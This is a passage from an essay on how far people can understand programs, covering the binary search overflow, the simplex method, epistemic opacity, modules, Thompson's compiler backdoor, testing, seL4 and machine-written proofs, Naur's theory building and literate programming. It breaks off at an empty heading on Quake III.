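Most programs are unlike the Collatz loop, and a programmer can work out what they do in any one case, but there may be far too many cases to check. A program with 40 independent yes/no settings has 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A person checking one a second would need about 35,000 years. A computer checking a million a second would finish in 13 days, but with 80 settings it would need 38 billion years.

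Such numbers matter less than they seem to, because people rarely understand things one case at a time. The algebra for Newton's method covers infinitely many numbers in a few lines. If the 40 settings don't affect one another, 80 checks cover everything. If they interact only in pairs, the 780 pairs have four combinations each and need 3,120 checks. The trillion combinations matter only if any of them might behave in its own way, which depends on the program's design.

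For the worst programs, computer scientists have generally assumed that no shortcut exists. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a precise form of this assumption, the work needed to solve certain problems about finding a combination of yes/no values that meets a list of conditions must grow exponentially with the number of values. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI has released a manuscript by one of its AI models with a claimed disproof of the hypothesis, and the scientists who proposed the hypothesis are among those examining the manuscript. Even if the disproof holds, the work could grow more slowly than exponentially and still be far too much for any computer.

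A large number of cases can hide a simple mistake from people who have studied the code closely. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described one in binary search, the standard way to find an item in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle item, discards the half that can't contain the target, and repeats. Two variables, low and high, mark the ends of the part that remains, and this line finds the middle:

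```
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

It looks obviously right. But in Java an "int" has 32 bits and can't exceed 2,147,483,647. A sum above that limit wraps round to the negative numbers, which amounts to subtracting 2³², or 4,294,967,296. Here is the line at work with a low of 1,500,000,000 and a high of 1,600,000,000:

| Step | Ordinary arithmetic | 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| low + high | 3,100,000,000 | −1,194,967,296 |
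| divided by 2 | 1,550,000,000 | −597,483,648 |

A list has no negative positions, so a Java program stops with an error, and in C the result is unpredictable. A real search of such a long list would fail even sooner if the target were in the upper half, because low would become 800,000,001 on the second round and low + high would already be too large. Writing low + (high − low) / 2 instead fixes this, because the result never goes above high.

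Jon Bentley published a binary search with this fault in his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*, where he proved the program correct and then tested it. The fault went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch, who had attended Bentley's lecture on the algorithm, made the same mistake in Java's standard library, where it lasted about nine years until it broke somebody's program. His article also offered a repair for C that relied on behaviour the C standard doesn't guarantee. Antoine Trux, an engineer at Nokia, pointed this out, and Bloch corrected it in 2008.

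The variables low and high can form about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs, so testing them all would take 73 years at a billion tests a second. The fault appears only in lists of about a billion items or more, which Bloch says were inconceivable in the 1980s. Testing was therefore unlikely to find it, but a programmer could have found it quickly by asking how large the sum of low and high could get. Bentley's proof missed it because it treated the computer's integers as ordinary whole numbers, for which the line is correct.

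### Decades without an explanation

Experts knew every step of the simplex method but could not explain why it worked as well as it did. George Dantzig devised it for linear programming, finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are simple sums. Suppose a workshop earns 3 on each table and 2 on each chair, and can make at most four items a day, including at most three tables. On a graph, the possible plans fill a shape with four corners, and at least one corner must be a best plan. The simplex method starts at a corner and keeps moving to a better neighbouring one. Here it goes from making nothing (earning 0) to three tables (9), and then to three tables and a chair (11). It stops there because the only other neighbouring corner, four chairs, earns 8.

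Each move is called a pivot. Real problems may have thousands of variables, and their shapes have far too many corners to list. Yet *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) reports that users have found since 1948 that the number of pivots grows only roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. In 1982 Dantzig still called the method's power "a constant surprise", according to CWI's *Unlocking the mysteries of the Simplex algorithm*.

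Mathematicians knew that the simplex method could be terribly slow in theory, even though it worked well in everyday use. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty described a slightly squashed cube on which Dantzig's original rule for choosing the next corner visits every corner before it reaches the best one. That takes seven pivots in three dimensions and about 1.1 trillion in 40, because the number of corners doubles with each dimension. Researchers have since built bad cases for almost every major rule, and they are still adding more. *Finding Short Paths on Simple Polytopes* (2026) cites a paper of the same year by Black that covers many rules.

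Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, reconciled the simplex method's slow worst cases with its speed in practice. They started with the worst possible problem and changed its numbers slightly at random. They proved that, on average, a version of the simplex method solves the changed problem in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and of one divided by the size of the random changes. On this view, the slow cases depend on precise combinations of numbers, and real-world measurements are seldom that precise.

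This was a real explanation, but a loose one. With n limits, d variables and noise of size σ, their bound grows like n⁸⁶ × d⁵⁵ / σ³⁰. For only ten limits, the first factor is already 10⁸⁶. Others tightened the bound over the next two decades, most recently Huiberts, Lee and Zhang in 2023, and then Bach and Huiberts. The improvement is easiest to see in what happens to the main term of each bound when the noise becomes 100 times smaller:

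| Bound | Dependence on noise | Growth when noise shrinks 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Spielman and Teng | 1/σ³⁰ | 10⁶⁰ times |
| Huiberts, Lee and Zhang | 1/σ^1.5 | 1,000 times |
| Bach and Huiberts | 1/σ^0.5 | 10 times |

Bach and Huiberts also proved that no simplex method can depend on the noise much less than theirs does. But the proofs still leave a wide gap between the least and most that the running time could depend on the number of variables, so the claim in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way To Optimize* (2025) that the leading approach "can't get any better" goes too far. Their method also differs from the ones in commercial software, because it chooses part of its route at random to make the proof work. They say that explaining the simplex method's speed in practice is still a major challenge.

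*Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) seems to give a more convincing kind of explanation, because it is closer to the software people use. Its mathematics includes some features of good implementations, such as rescaling the input and tolerating tiny violations of the limits, and it proves that with them the method runs in polynomial time. *Polynomial sequences of Simplex pivots on 0/1-polytopes* (November 2026) proves that a reasonably short sequence of pivots always exists for problems whose corners have only 0s and 1s as coordinates, which had been an open question. A short route between corners doesn't guarantee this, because some pivots change the method's internal records without moving to a new corner.

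Throughout these decades, any competent programmer could learn the steps of the simplex method and the proof that its answer is the best one. This practical understanding was enough to run factories with it. But nobody could learn, from the code or from anyone else, why the method finished so quickly.

### Opaque to whom, and when?

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. These are roughly the elements that matter for judging whether to trust the result. The process is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Avoiding opacity therefore requires understanding every relevant part.

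The definitions make opacity relative, so the square-root function is opaque to somebody who has never seen it but may not be an hour later. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to people, because no human could examine and justify every computation in them. He also allows that new mathematics might one day replace some simulations with exact solutions, and that the opacity would then disappear. The old computation would be no shorter, but nobody would need to follow it.

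Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the definition leaves two things unclear. The first is what it means to "know" an element, which could mean knowing that it exists, what it is for, what goes in and comes out, or whether its result is correct. The second is which elements count as relevant. If the elements are large, such as the state of a simulated climate at each moment, there may be few enough for a scientist to know them, and the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Either way, the definition doesn't clearly make simulations opaque. Beisbart instead proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

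The objection is a good one, and it also applies to the idea of understanding "every part" of a program. Anyone can know all nine lines of the Collatz function. A run from 27 has 111 steps, and knowing each of them would add little. People lack a reason that covers all the runs, and that reason is not a part of the program. Beisbart's version handles this better because it concerns why outcomes arise and doesn't require a list of elements.

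Philosophers also disagree about where opacity comes from. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* attributes it to scientists not following good software engineering practice, and denies that human limits are the cause. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity does not come from the limitations of the people involved. Both can be right about different programs. Better practice would have helped the people who tried to check Georgiev's 6,000 lines of Pascal, but it would not show whether the Collatz loop always stops.

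### Which obstacles are permanent?

Undecidability is the only absolute obstacle of the three, because faster computers and better mathematics will never produce the general checker. Most programs don't need one, though. The exceptions are programs such as interpreters, whose inputs are also programs. Programmers have a lot of control over the number of cases, because they decide how many of the 40 settings can affect one another. Research can supply missing theory, but its timing is unpredictable. Spielman and Teng's result came 53 years after people first used the simplex method, and the explanation is still incomplete.

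For most ordinary software, one person could in principle understand any chosen part, including how it works and, if the records survive, why it is there. Knowing what the whole program will do on every input is much harder, and for some programs it is impossible. We can't always tell in advance which programs those are. For example, someone may prove that the Collatz loop always stops, or the usual axioms may not be enough to settle the question.

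## When can modules, tests and proofs replace understanding?

Programmers rely every day on code they have never read. They can do this with some safety if they use the code only through a fixed interface, if somebody has tested it on well-chosen examples, or if somebody has proved that it meets its specification. These methods differ in what they let a programmer leave unknown and in how they fail.

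### Hiding decisions inside modules

A module is a piece of a program that one person or team can take charge of. Its interface is what everyone else has to know about it: the names of its functions, their inputs and their outputs. Around 1970, most programmers who divided a program into modules made one module for each processing step. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, argued against this, with a small indexing program as the example.

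The program reads lines of text, such as book titles, and makes every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. "Notes on Programming" also gives "on Programming Notes" and "Programming Notes on". The program then prints all the shifts in alphabetical order, so a reader can look up a title under any of its words.

Parnas described two designs. In the first, one module reads the lines into memory, packing the characters four to a unit of storage. A second makes a table of where each shift begins, a third sorts the table, a fourth prints the result, and a master module runs the others in order. The modules share the tables, so anyone writing a module must know how the tables are laid out.

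In the second design, a line-storage module keeps the text, and no other module depends on how it does so. Other code calls a function to get, say, the third character of the second word of line 5. The module for shifts is similar. Code that uses it gets the same results whether the module stores every shift in full or works out each character on demand.

Parnas then listed five decisions that somebody might later want to change. For each one, a programmer would have to relearn and edit these modules:

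| Change | Modules affected in the first design | Modules affected in the second design |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different input format | Input | Input |
| Stop keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Stop packing characters four to a unit | Every module | Line storage |
| Store the shifts in full instead of indexing them | Shifts, sorting, output | Shifts |
| Sort gradually instead of all at once | Sorting, output | Sorting |

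Parnas's principle of information hiding says that each module should hide one design decision from all the others. The two designs could use the same algorithms and data, and he noted that the finished programs might even be identical. Information hiding benefits only the people who read and change the code. In the first design, nobody can understand the output module without learning something about the modules that filled its tables. Parnas thought the second design avoided this, but he called that a subjective judgment, and the practical trial he mentioned was in student projects.

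The method depends on guessing correctly which decisions will change. If the index later has to show a page number beside each title, the input module must read the number, line storage must keep it, and the output module must print it. Parnas also found that his own second design revealed too much. Its interface for shifts specified their order, which ruled out a version that produced them already in alphabetical order. That version would have left the sorting module with nothing to do.

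### Leaky abstractions

Even a well-designed interface can't hide everything. Levy and Feitelson's interviewees complained that black boxes leak. The programmer Joel Spolsky had already written in a 2002 blog post, *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*, that all non-trivial abstractions leak to some degree. By an abstraction, he meant a simplified picture of something more complicated underneath.

In one of his examples, a program adds up the whole numbers in a table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Going along the rows gives the same total as going down the columns, but may take a different amount of time. C stores each row directly after the previous one. When a table is too big for memory, the computer moves data between disk and memory in fixed-size blocks called pages. If a number takes 4 bytes and a page holds 4,096 bytes, one page holds 1,024 neighbouring numbers.

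A program that goes along the rows uses everything on a page before it needs the next, so the machine loads about 98,000 pages. A program that goes down the columns needs a different page for each successive number. If memory holds fewer than 10,000 pages, the machine will typically have discarded each page before the program needs the next number on it, so it loads a page 100 million times. At a tenth of a millisecond per load, the first program spends about 10 seconds loading pages and the second almost three hours. The two programs differ only in the order of two lines, and a programmer who knows nothing about pages has no reason to think the order matters.

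Other leaks change the result. Spolsky describes an office that keeps its users' files on another machine, with software that makes those files look local. Some users have a file there with an instruction to forward their e-mail. If the other machine is down when a message arrives, the mail program finds no such file and doesn't forward the message. The program works as its programmers intended, but they assumed that a missing file means the user never wrote one.

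Spolsky concluded that abstractions save programmers time when working but not when learning. Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* includes the objection that his law of leaky abstractions is too dogmatic and misses the point. Software for very large whole numbers, for example, gives the same answers however the machine multiplies. Without abstractions, every piece of code would depend on every other, and nobody could maintain it.

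The objection is fair, but a programmer may still suddenly need to know how a component works, often by a deadline. Relying on the component is reasonable if somebody could find out in time, so it matters that a component can be understood in principle, even when nobody currently understands it.

### What the source code doesn't show

Someone who reads a program's source code can still miss what the program does, because the machine runs the output of a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code. Hardly anyone looks inside the compiler. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how an attacker could exploit this, building up the attack in three stages.

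The first stage is a program that prints its own source code. Writing one is a well-known puzzle, and such a program can carry any amount of extra text.

The second stage shows that a compiled compiler can contain information that its source code lacks. C programmers write \n for the character that starts a new line. The C compiler is written in C, and its source code in effect defines \n as \n. This circular definition works because somebody once wrote the character's number, 10, there instead, compiled the compiler, and then replaced the number with \n. Each new compiler gets the 10 from the one that compiled it.

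In the third stage, Thompson changed the compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program's source code and added a secret password when compiling it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon have noticed this, so he added a second change that made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes again. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. From then on, the compiler's clean source produced a corrupted compiler, and the login program's clean source produced a program that accepted the secret password.

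The attack consists of only 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, obtained the original code from Thompson and ran it on a simulated machine. The corrupted compiler was 12,918 bytes long, compared with 10,724 for the uncorrupted one, and it reproduced itself from clean source as Thompson had said. In the 1970s Thompson had arranged for another group to take a copy. The group noticed something was wrong because a mistake in that version made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself.

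Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, that leaves almost nothing to trust, since even a programmer who writes everything alone needs a processor that somebody else made. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*, his 2009 dissertation, thought the real problem was that people had no practical way to check what they trusted, and he provided one. In the simplest case, where a compiler should have compiled itself, the check has three steps:

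1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler from an independent origin.
2. Use the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the output of step 2 with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The compiler from step 1 will have different machine code from the suspect one, because a different compiler produced it. But if both are faithful to the source, they should behave alike, so the output of step 2 should match the suspect compiler exactly. An attacker could escape detection only by corrupting both compilers in compatible ways, without knowing which second compiler the defender will choose. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one he had deliberately corrupted.

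A match shows only that the source code accurately describes the compiler. Somebody still has to read the source, because it may contain mistakes or openly malicious code. Cox says that almost nobody checks whether the programs they download match the published source code, and that attackers have much easier methods than Thompson's.

### What tests can show

A tester can check a component without knowing how it works, using only an input and a way to recognise a right answer. For example, someone who has never heard of Newton's method can test a square-root function by squaring its result.

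Testing every input is difficult because there can be so many. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) gives the example of a circuit in Dijkstra's university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Each multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, but trying all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years.

Faster machines have not made it practical to test a function on every pair of 32-bit numbers. There are 2⁶⁴ pairs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and testing them all at a billion a second would take some 585 years. A function of a single 32-bit number has only 4.3 billion inputs, which would take just over four seconds at the same rate. In such cases testing can prove that a function has no bugs, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out.

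That title is a version of Dijkstra's best-known remark. He also argued, less famously, that you can only sample the behaviour of a component you treat as a black box, so a convincing case that it is correct has to use knowledge of its structure. He concluded that programmers should write programs whose structure makes such a case possible.

He also argued that the demand becomes stricter as a program grows. If each of N parts has a probability p of being correct, the probability that the whole program is correct is roughly pᴺ. A program of 1,000 parts has a 37% chance of being correct if each part is 99.9% likely to be correct, and a 0.004% chance if each is 99% likely to be. The formula is approximate because it assumes the parts are independent and leaves out faults that arise only between them.

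Well-chosen tests can still find many faults. The faulty line that Bloch described, (low + high) / 2, takes two 32-bit numbers. If a tester puts it in its own function and passes the largest possible value, 2,147,483,647, for both inputs, the function returns −1. Even random testing would have exposed the fault, because the sum overflows for about half of all pairs of non-negative inputs. People missed it because they tested the line as part of a whole search, where only an enormous list reveals the fault. Dividing a program into small functions therefore also makes faults easier to find with tests.

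Choosing the largest value as a test takes some understanding, since the tester has to know that the machine's numbers have a limit. Random tests require less understanding but give a weaker result. If one input in a million fails, three million random tests have a 95% chance of hitting a failure. So if all three million pass, the failure rate is probably lower than one in a million. But one in a million of 1.8 × 10¹⁹ inputs is still about 18 trillion. That many failing inputs may be acceptable in a game, but not in a program whose inputs an attacker can choose.

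Programmers also keep old tests and run them again after every change. If the author of a function left a test for empty lists, a later programmer who breaks that case will find out within minutes, even if they didn't know the case mattered. This works only for behaviour that somebody thought to check.

### What the seL4 proof established

A proof can cover inputs that nobody will ever try. One of the best-known examples is seL4, a microkernel, or very small version of the central part of an operating system. That part has unlimited control of the machine, so a fault in it can undermine every other program. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the behaviour of its C code always matches an abstract specification. The proof rules out crashes and endless loops inside the kernel, and shows that no program can break the kernel with a malformed request. No general method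 could settle such questions for every program, but the researchers designed seL4 so that they could prove these properties.

The proof had two stages. The first showed that a detailed design, which could run on a simulated machine, agreed with the abstract specification. The second showed that the C code agreed with the design. A program called Isabelle checked every step.

Most of the work went into invariants, which are statements that hold before and after every operation. The team proved more than 150 of them. For example, if an object in the kernel refers to a second object, there is a way to get from the second back to the first, so the kernel can find and remove every reference to an object before deleting it. An invariant is a reason that covers all possible runs at once, and nobody has found such a reason for the Collatz loop.

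The kernel has 8,700 lines of C. Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed it, counts 7,500 of them as verified. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including 9 spent on methods and tools that other projects could reuse.

Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another processor had found 16 defects. The proof found another 144. Many were typing mistakes or misreadings of the design, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. The difference is large, though it may overstate the proof's advantage because the kernel had not yet been used heavily.

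Someone building on the seL4 kernel can work from its abstract specification instead of reading the C code. The specification is a third as long and uses simpler ideas. Changing the kernel is harder. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code but broke invariants that much of the proof relied on, and proving everything again took about a person-year. Adjusting the proof for a simple new operation, though, took less than a week.

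### What lies outside the proof

Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the kernel's start-up code and 600 lines of hand-written machine-level code all worked correctly. The project's current list of assumptions, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, is slightly shorter but still includes the hardware, the start-up code and any device that can write directly to memory. On some processors, users no longer have to trust the compiler, because automatic tools check the compiled machine code against the C code. For this one program, that check blocks Thompson's attack, provided the tools are sound. A separate proof that the kernel keeps data secret doesn't cover what an attacker might learn by timing its responses.

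Klein and colleagues also conceded that the specification may not be what people wanted, but pointed out that a mistake is easier to find in a short specification than in the code.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for faults in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with formal proofs of correctness. A distributed system runs on several computers that cooperate over a network. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Some crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

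The bugs arose outside the proofs, when something broke an assumption that a proof relied on, mostly where verified code met unverified code. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of course notes on the paper, also lists faults in the specifications and in how people used the proof-checking tools. A specification can omit something important, such as whether the system may carry out a bank transfer twice if the network delivers the request twice.

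Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, describes a similar gap in programs based on Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent across several computers. Raft has a formal specification, but Antithesis found that programmers still made mistakes when they turned it into code. The company has an interest in saying so, but it is right that a proof about a design doesn't cover code that nobody has proved to follow the design.

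Tests and proofs therefore complement each other. A proof covers every input but only for an idealised machine, while a test tries only a few inputs but runs on the real machine with all the unverified parts. Fonseca and colleagues could find bugs by testing because the proofs had not covered those parts.

### The dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists argued about the value of such proofs long before anyone completed one on this scale. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis claimed in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that proofs of programs would never play the part in software that proofs play in mathematics, however people obtained them. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use the result elsewhere. Even then, "only a tiny fraction" of theorems come to be understood and believed by any sizable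 group (quoted in Koenig, *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages*, 2014). They argued that nobody would give a program proof that attention, because it is long and dull.

They also objected on practical grounds that real specifications are complicated and real programs keep changing. Programs also lack continuity. A slightly thinner beam makes a bridge slightly weaker, but one wrong character can make a program do something completely different. So a proof that one version of a program is correct may be little evidence that the next version is.

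Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* that they had made some excellent observations but drawn the wrong conclusions from them. He thought they had presented a choice between sensible engineering without any proofs and the unrealistic hopes of the most naive enthusiasts, although he admitted that there were quite a few such enthusiasts. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, agreed that proving theorems and writing programs are both social activities. But they saw no conflict between that and machine-checked proof, which they thought should make it easier for people to work together.

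The experience with seL4 supports parts of both positions. The work needed to add that one feature shows that De Millo and his colleagues were right about change, but they underestimated what a checking program can do. Very few people can have read all 3,500 pages of the proof, and it is credible because every step passed Isabelle's checks, not because a community has discussed it.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that no proof can guarantee what a real machine will do, because a proof is about a program as an abstract object, running on an abstract machine whose rules we define. A running program is a physical process, so we have to observe a particular chip to find out whether it follows those rules, and it may not.

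Several computer scientists protested that nobody who worked on program proofs believed otherwise. The seL4 project now says much the same as Fetzer on its website, noting that its proof does not apply if a cosmic ray changes the computer's memory. Fetzer was right about this limit, but all applied mathematics has it, and engineers still calculate the loads on a bridge. With the proof, people can check a short list of assumptions by other means instead of checking thousands of lines of doubtful code.

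### Proofs that a machine writes

Writing proofs is taking less human effort, because AI systems can now write many of them. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 12,504 formal specifications, asking for both a program and a proof that it met the specification. The success rate was 82% in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These were mostly small tasks, far from the scale of an operating-system kernel.

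In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, described a larger case. An AI system had rewritten zlib, a widely used program for compressing data, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. Kiran Gopinathan then tested the result with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and found two faults, which he reported in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. One was in the software that runs Lean programs, the other in an unproved part of the rewritten program that reads archive files. Both lay outside what the proof covered, as in the systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined.

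A person who relies on a result doesn't need to follow its proof if a checking program has accepted the proof. This is easier to accept for software than for mathematics, because mathematicians want to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true, whereas the user of a compression program only wants their files back.

Somebody still has to understand the statement that the machine proved. Suppose the specification of a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a machine could quickly prove it. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the items in the input. Someone who wrote the proof by hand would probably notice the omission, but someone who only saw that the checker had accepted the proof might miss it.

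People also learn from writing proofs. In the first stage of the seL4 work, the proof led to about 500 changes to the specification and design, roughly half of them to fix real errors. If a machine writes the proof, it may find and fix the same errors, but the designers will learn less about their design unless they study what it did.

### Trust without insight

Programmers sometimes can't prove that a method is correct or inspect how it works, and have only evidence that it usually gives good results. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended trust based on such evidence in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), a paper about computer simulations in science. They accepted Humphreys' view that no person can survey every step of a simulation, but denied that trusting its result requires doing so. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a scientist may justifiably believe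 a simulation's result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

They named four sources of evidence that a program is reliable. Scientists can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results agree with measurements. Scientists can also check whether the results stay much the same when they vary the model, look at how well the same methods have worked in the past, and draw on the judgment of experts. None of this requires anyone to follow the whole computation. The programmers whom Levy and Feitelson interviewed judged outside packages in much the same way.

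The main objection is that people can establish reliability only for the conditions they have tried. A weather model that forecasts well in ordinary years may do badly in a different climate. In software, the conditions can change without anyone deciding to change them. All four kinds of evidence would have given people reason to trust the faulty search in Java's standard library until computers had enough memory to hold the longer lists that made it fail.

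Durán and Formanek could answer that their evidence includes more than past success, since an expert who knows how a model works may be able to say which new conditions are safe. That is true, but the expert is using some white-box understanding, so one person still needs insight even if everyone else does without it. Someone who has only the record of past results can trust the program as long as it is used under conditions the record covers, so they need to know which conditions those are.

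## What do code and comments preserve?

Source code fixes every step the machine will take. Yet programmers who inherit a program, with all of its code in front of them, often can't change it safely. Suppose a public library's lending program contains these lines:

```
if days_late > 3:
    charge_fine(borrower)
```

Anyone who reads Python can see that fines begin on the fourth day, but not why the limit is 3. It may be a courtesy to borrowers. Or perhaps nobody empties the returns box between Friday evening and Monday, so a book that was due on Friday and came back that evening looks three days late. If the staff start emptying the box every day, the limit should come down only if it was meant to allow for the weekend. The code is the same in both cases, and the reason is part of the "unboxable" knowledge that Levy and Feitelson described. The author may forget it too, since people forget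 even their own code.

### Naur's theory of the program

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, using the term as the philosopher Gilbert Ryle did. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do certain things well and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them. To have Newton's theory of mechanics, for example, a person must see how his laws apply to pendulums and planets and recognise new cases of the same kind, not just recite the laws.

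Naur said that a programmer who has the theory of a program has three abilities that go beyond anything in the documents. In the library example they would look like this:

1. The programmer can explain how each part of the program relates to the world. The 3 stands for the days when nobody empties the box.
2. The programmer can justify each part. They can say why the program allows three days' grace instead of, say, recording Monday's returns as Friday's.
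3. The programmer can respond well to a demand for change. On hearing that the library will open on Saturdays, they think of this line at once.

To respond well to a request for a change, a programmer has to notice that it resembles something the program already does. Naur compared this to recognising a face or a tune, which people do without any criteria they could write down. He concluded that no document could hold a programmer's whole theory of the program.

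He supported this with two cases. In one, a group had written a compiler that worked very well, and a second group set out to extend it for a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group had the annotated code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and the first group's advice. When the first group reviewed the plans, it found that several major proposals did not use facilities that were already in the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. They relied instead on patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. The first group saw this instantly and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but so many additions had grown around it that it was no longer useful.

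The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time for years, starting when it was designed. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites, who had the documentation and full guidance, regularly ran into difficulties that the first group resolved easily.

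These cases show that motivated readers can fail to learn what they need from documents, but they are weaker evidence that such failure is inevitable. The compiler's documentation did discuss the facilities that the new group overlooked, so that part of the theory could be put into words. The new group either didn't find the discussion or didn't see that it applied. Naur would say that a text can't teach readers to see where it applies. But a better-organised text might have helped, and neither case included a group that had one.

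### Dead programs

In Naur's view, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and people notice its death only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. New programmers can keep a program alive by working closely with people who already have the theory, much as a music student learns from a teacher.

Naur wrote that reviving a dead program from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible", but he also called revival "at best costly" and warned that the new theory might differ from the original. These statements are consistent only if he meant that a new team cannot recover the original theory but can, with difficulty, build another. He thought the team would usually do better to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch.

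Miller's *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs* supports the stronger claim with Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. A person could know every true statement about juggling and still be unable to juggle. Having a theory includes knowing how to use it, so no text, video or other medium can contain one. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that a reader can't acquire a skill with the help of a text, as people do when they learn to juggle from books, with practice. A maintainer only needs to be able to acquire the skill this way.

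Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, warned about such programs nine years before Naur. A chapter on incomprehensible programs in his *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) describes large systems that teams had patched together over years and whose programmers had mostly left. Institutions then use these systems to make decisions, though nobody knows their rules any longer. The institutions can't change the rules, because any substantial change may break the system beyond repair, so the system can only grow.

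Weizenbaum made an exception for programs that are based on a well-understood scientific theory, because people can use the theory to work out why such a program has gone wrong. He meant theory in the ordinary textbook sense. His exception limits Naur's claim, since part of a program's theory may be public. If the author of a square-root function leaves, other programmers can still look up Newton's method, but they may not be able to find out why the tolerance is 0.001.

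### Writing programs for people to read

Donald Knuth was more hopeful about documents. In his 1984 article *Literate Programming*, he proposed that programmers should think of their main task as explaining to people what they want the computer to do. In his system, WEB, an author writes one file of short numbered sections, most of which have an explanation followed by a little code. A tool named WEAVE turns the file into a typeset document with an index. Another, TANGLE, extracts the code and puts it in the order the compiler needs, so the author can explain things in whatever order suits a reader.

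Knuth's example is a program that prints the first thousand prime numbers. It tests each odd number against a list of smaller primes, for which he allowed 30 places. Like the 3 in the library program, the 30 looks arbitrary, but a note beside it gives the condition it must meet: the square of the 30th prime must be greater than the last prime the program prints. The 30th prime is 113, and its square, 12,769, is greater than the thousandth prime, 7,919.

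That one-line note helps a programmer who wants to change the program to produce 10,000 primes. The 10,000th prime is 104,729, and the first prime whose square exceeds it is 331, the 67th, so the limit has to be at least 67. Without the note, the programmer would have to work this out from the code or wait for the program to fail.

Knuth also found that WEB improved his code. Suppose a function updates some data in two lines but must first check for bad input. In an ordinary program, a long block of error-handling code makes errors look like the function's main purpose, so programmers unconsciously keep it short. In WEB, that code gets its own section, where programmers naturally write it properly. Knuth reported that his literate programs took no longer in total to write and debug than ordinary ones, because he spent less time debugging.

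Knuth acknowledged that this evidence was weak. He warned readers to discount much of it as "the ravings of a fanatic", admitted that he could change WEB whenever it gave him trouble, and thought it might suit only computer scientists who like to write. There was also some evidence from other people. TANGLE has about 190 sections, and people successfully moved it to new kinds of computers from several manufacturers, typically by changing about 15 sections. But Knuth gave them sample changes to copy, and their adaptations didn't change the subtle parts of the program. Naur's second group had the harder job of extending a language.

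In a passage that Miller quotes, Knuth later accepted that programming is theory building but rejected Naur's claim that revival is impossible, calling it an "unproved assertion". He believed that better documentation could communicate everything people need to maintain and modify a program.

One of Knuth's arguments for WEB was that the program and its documentation are consistent with each other because they come from the same file. This argument is weaker than it looks, because sharing a file guarantees only that the code in the printed document is the code that runs. The explanation beside the code can still be false.

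### The constant in Quake III

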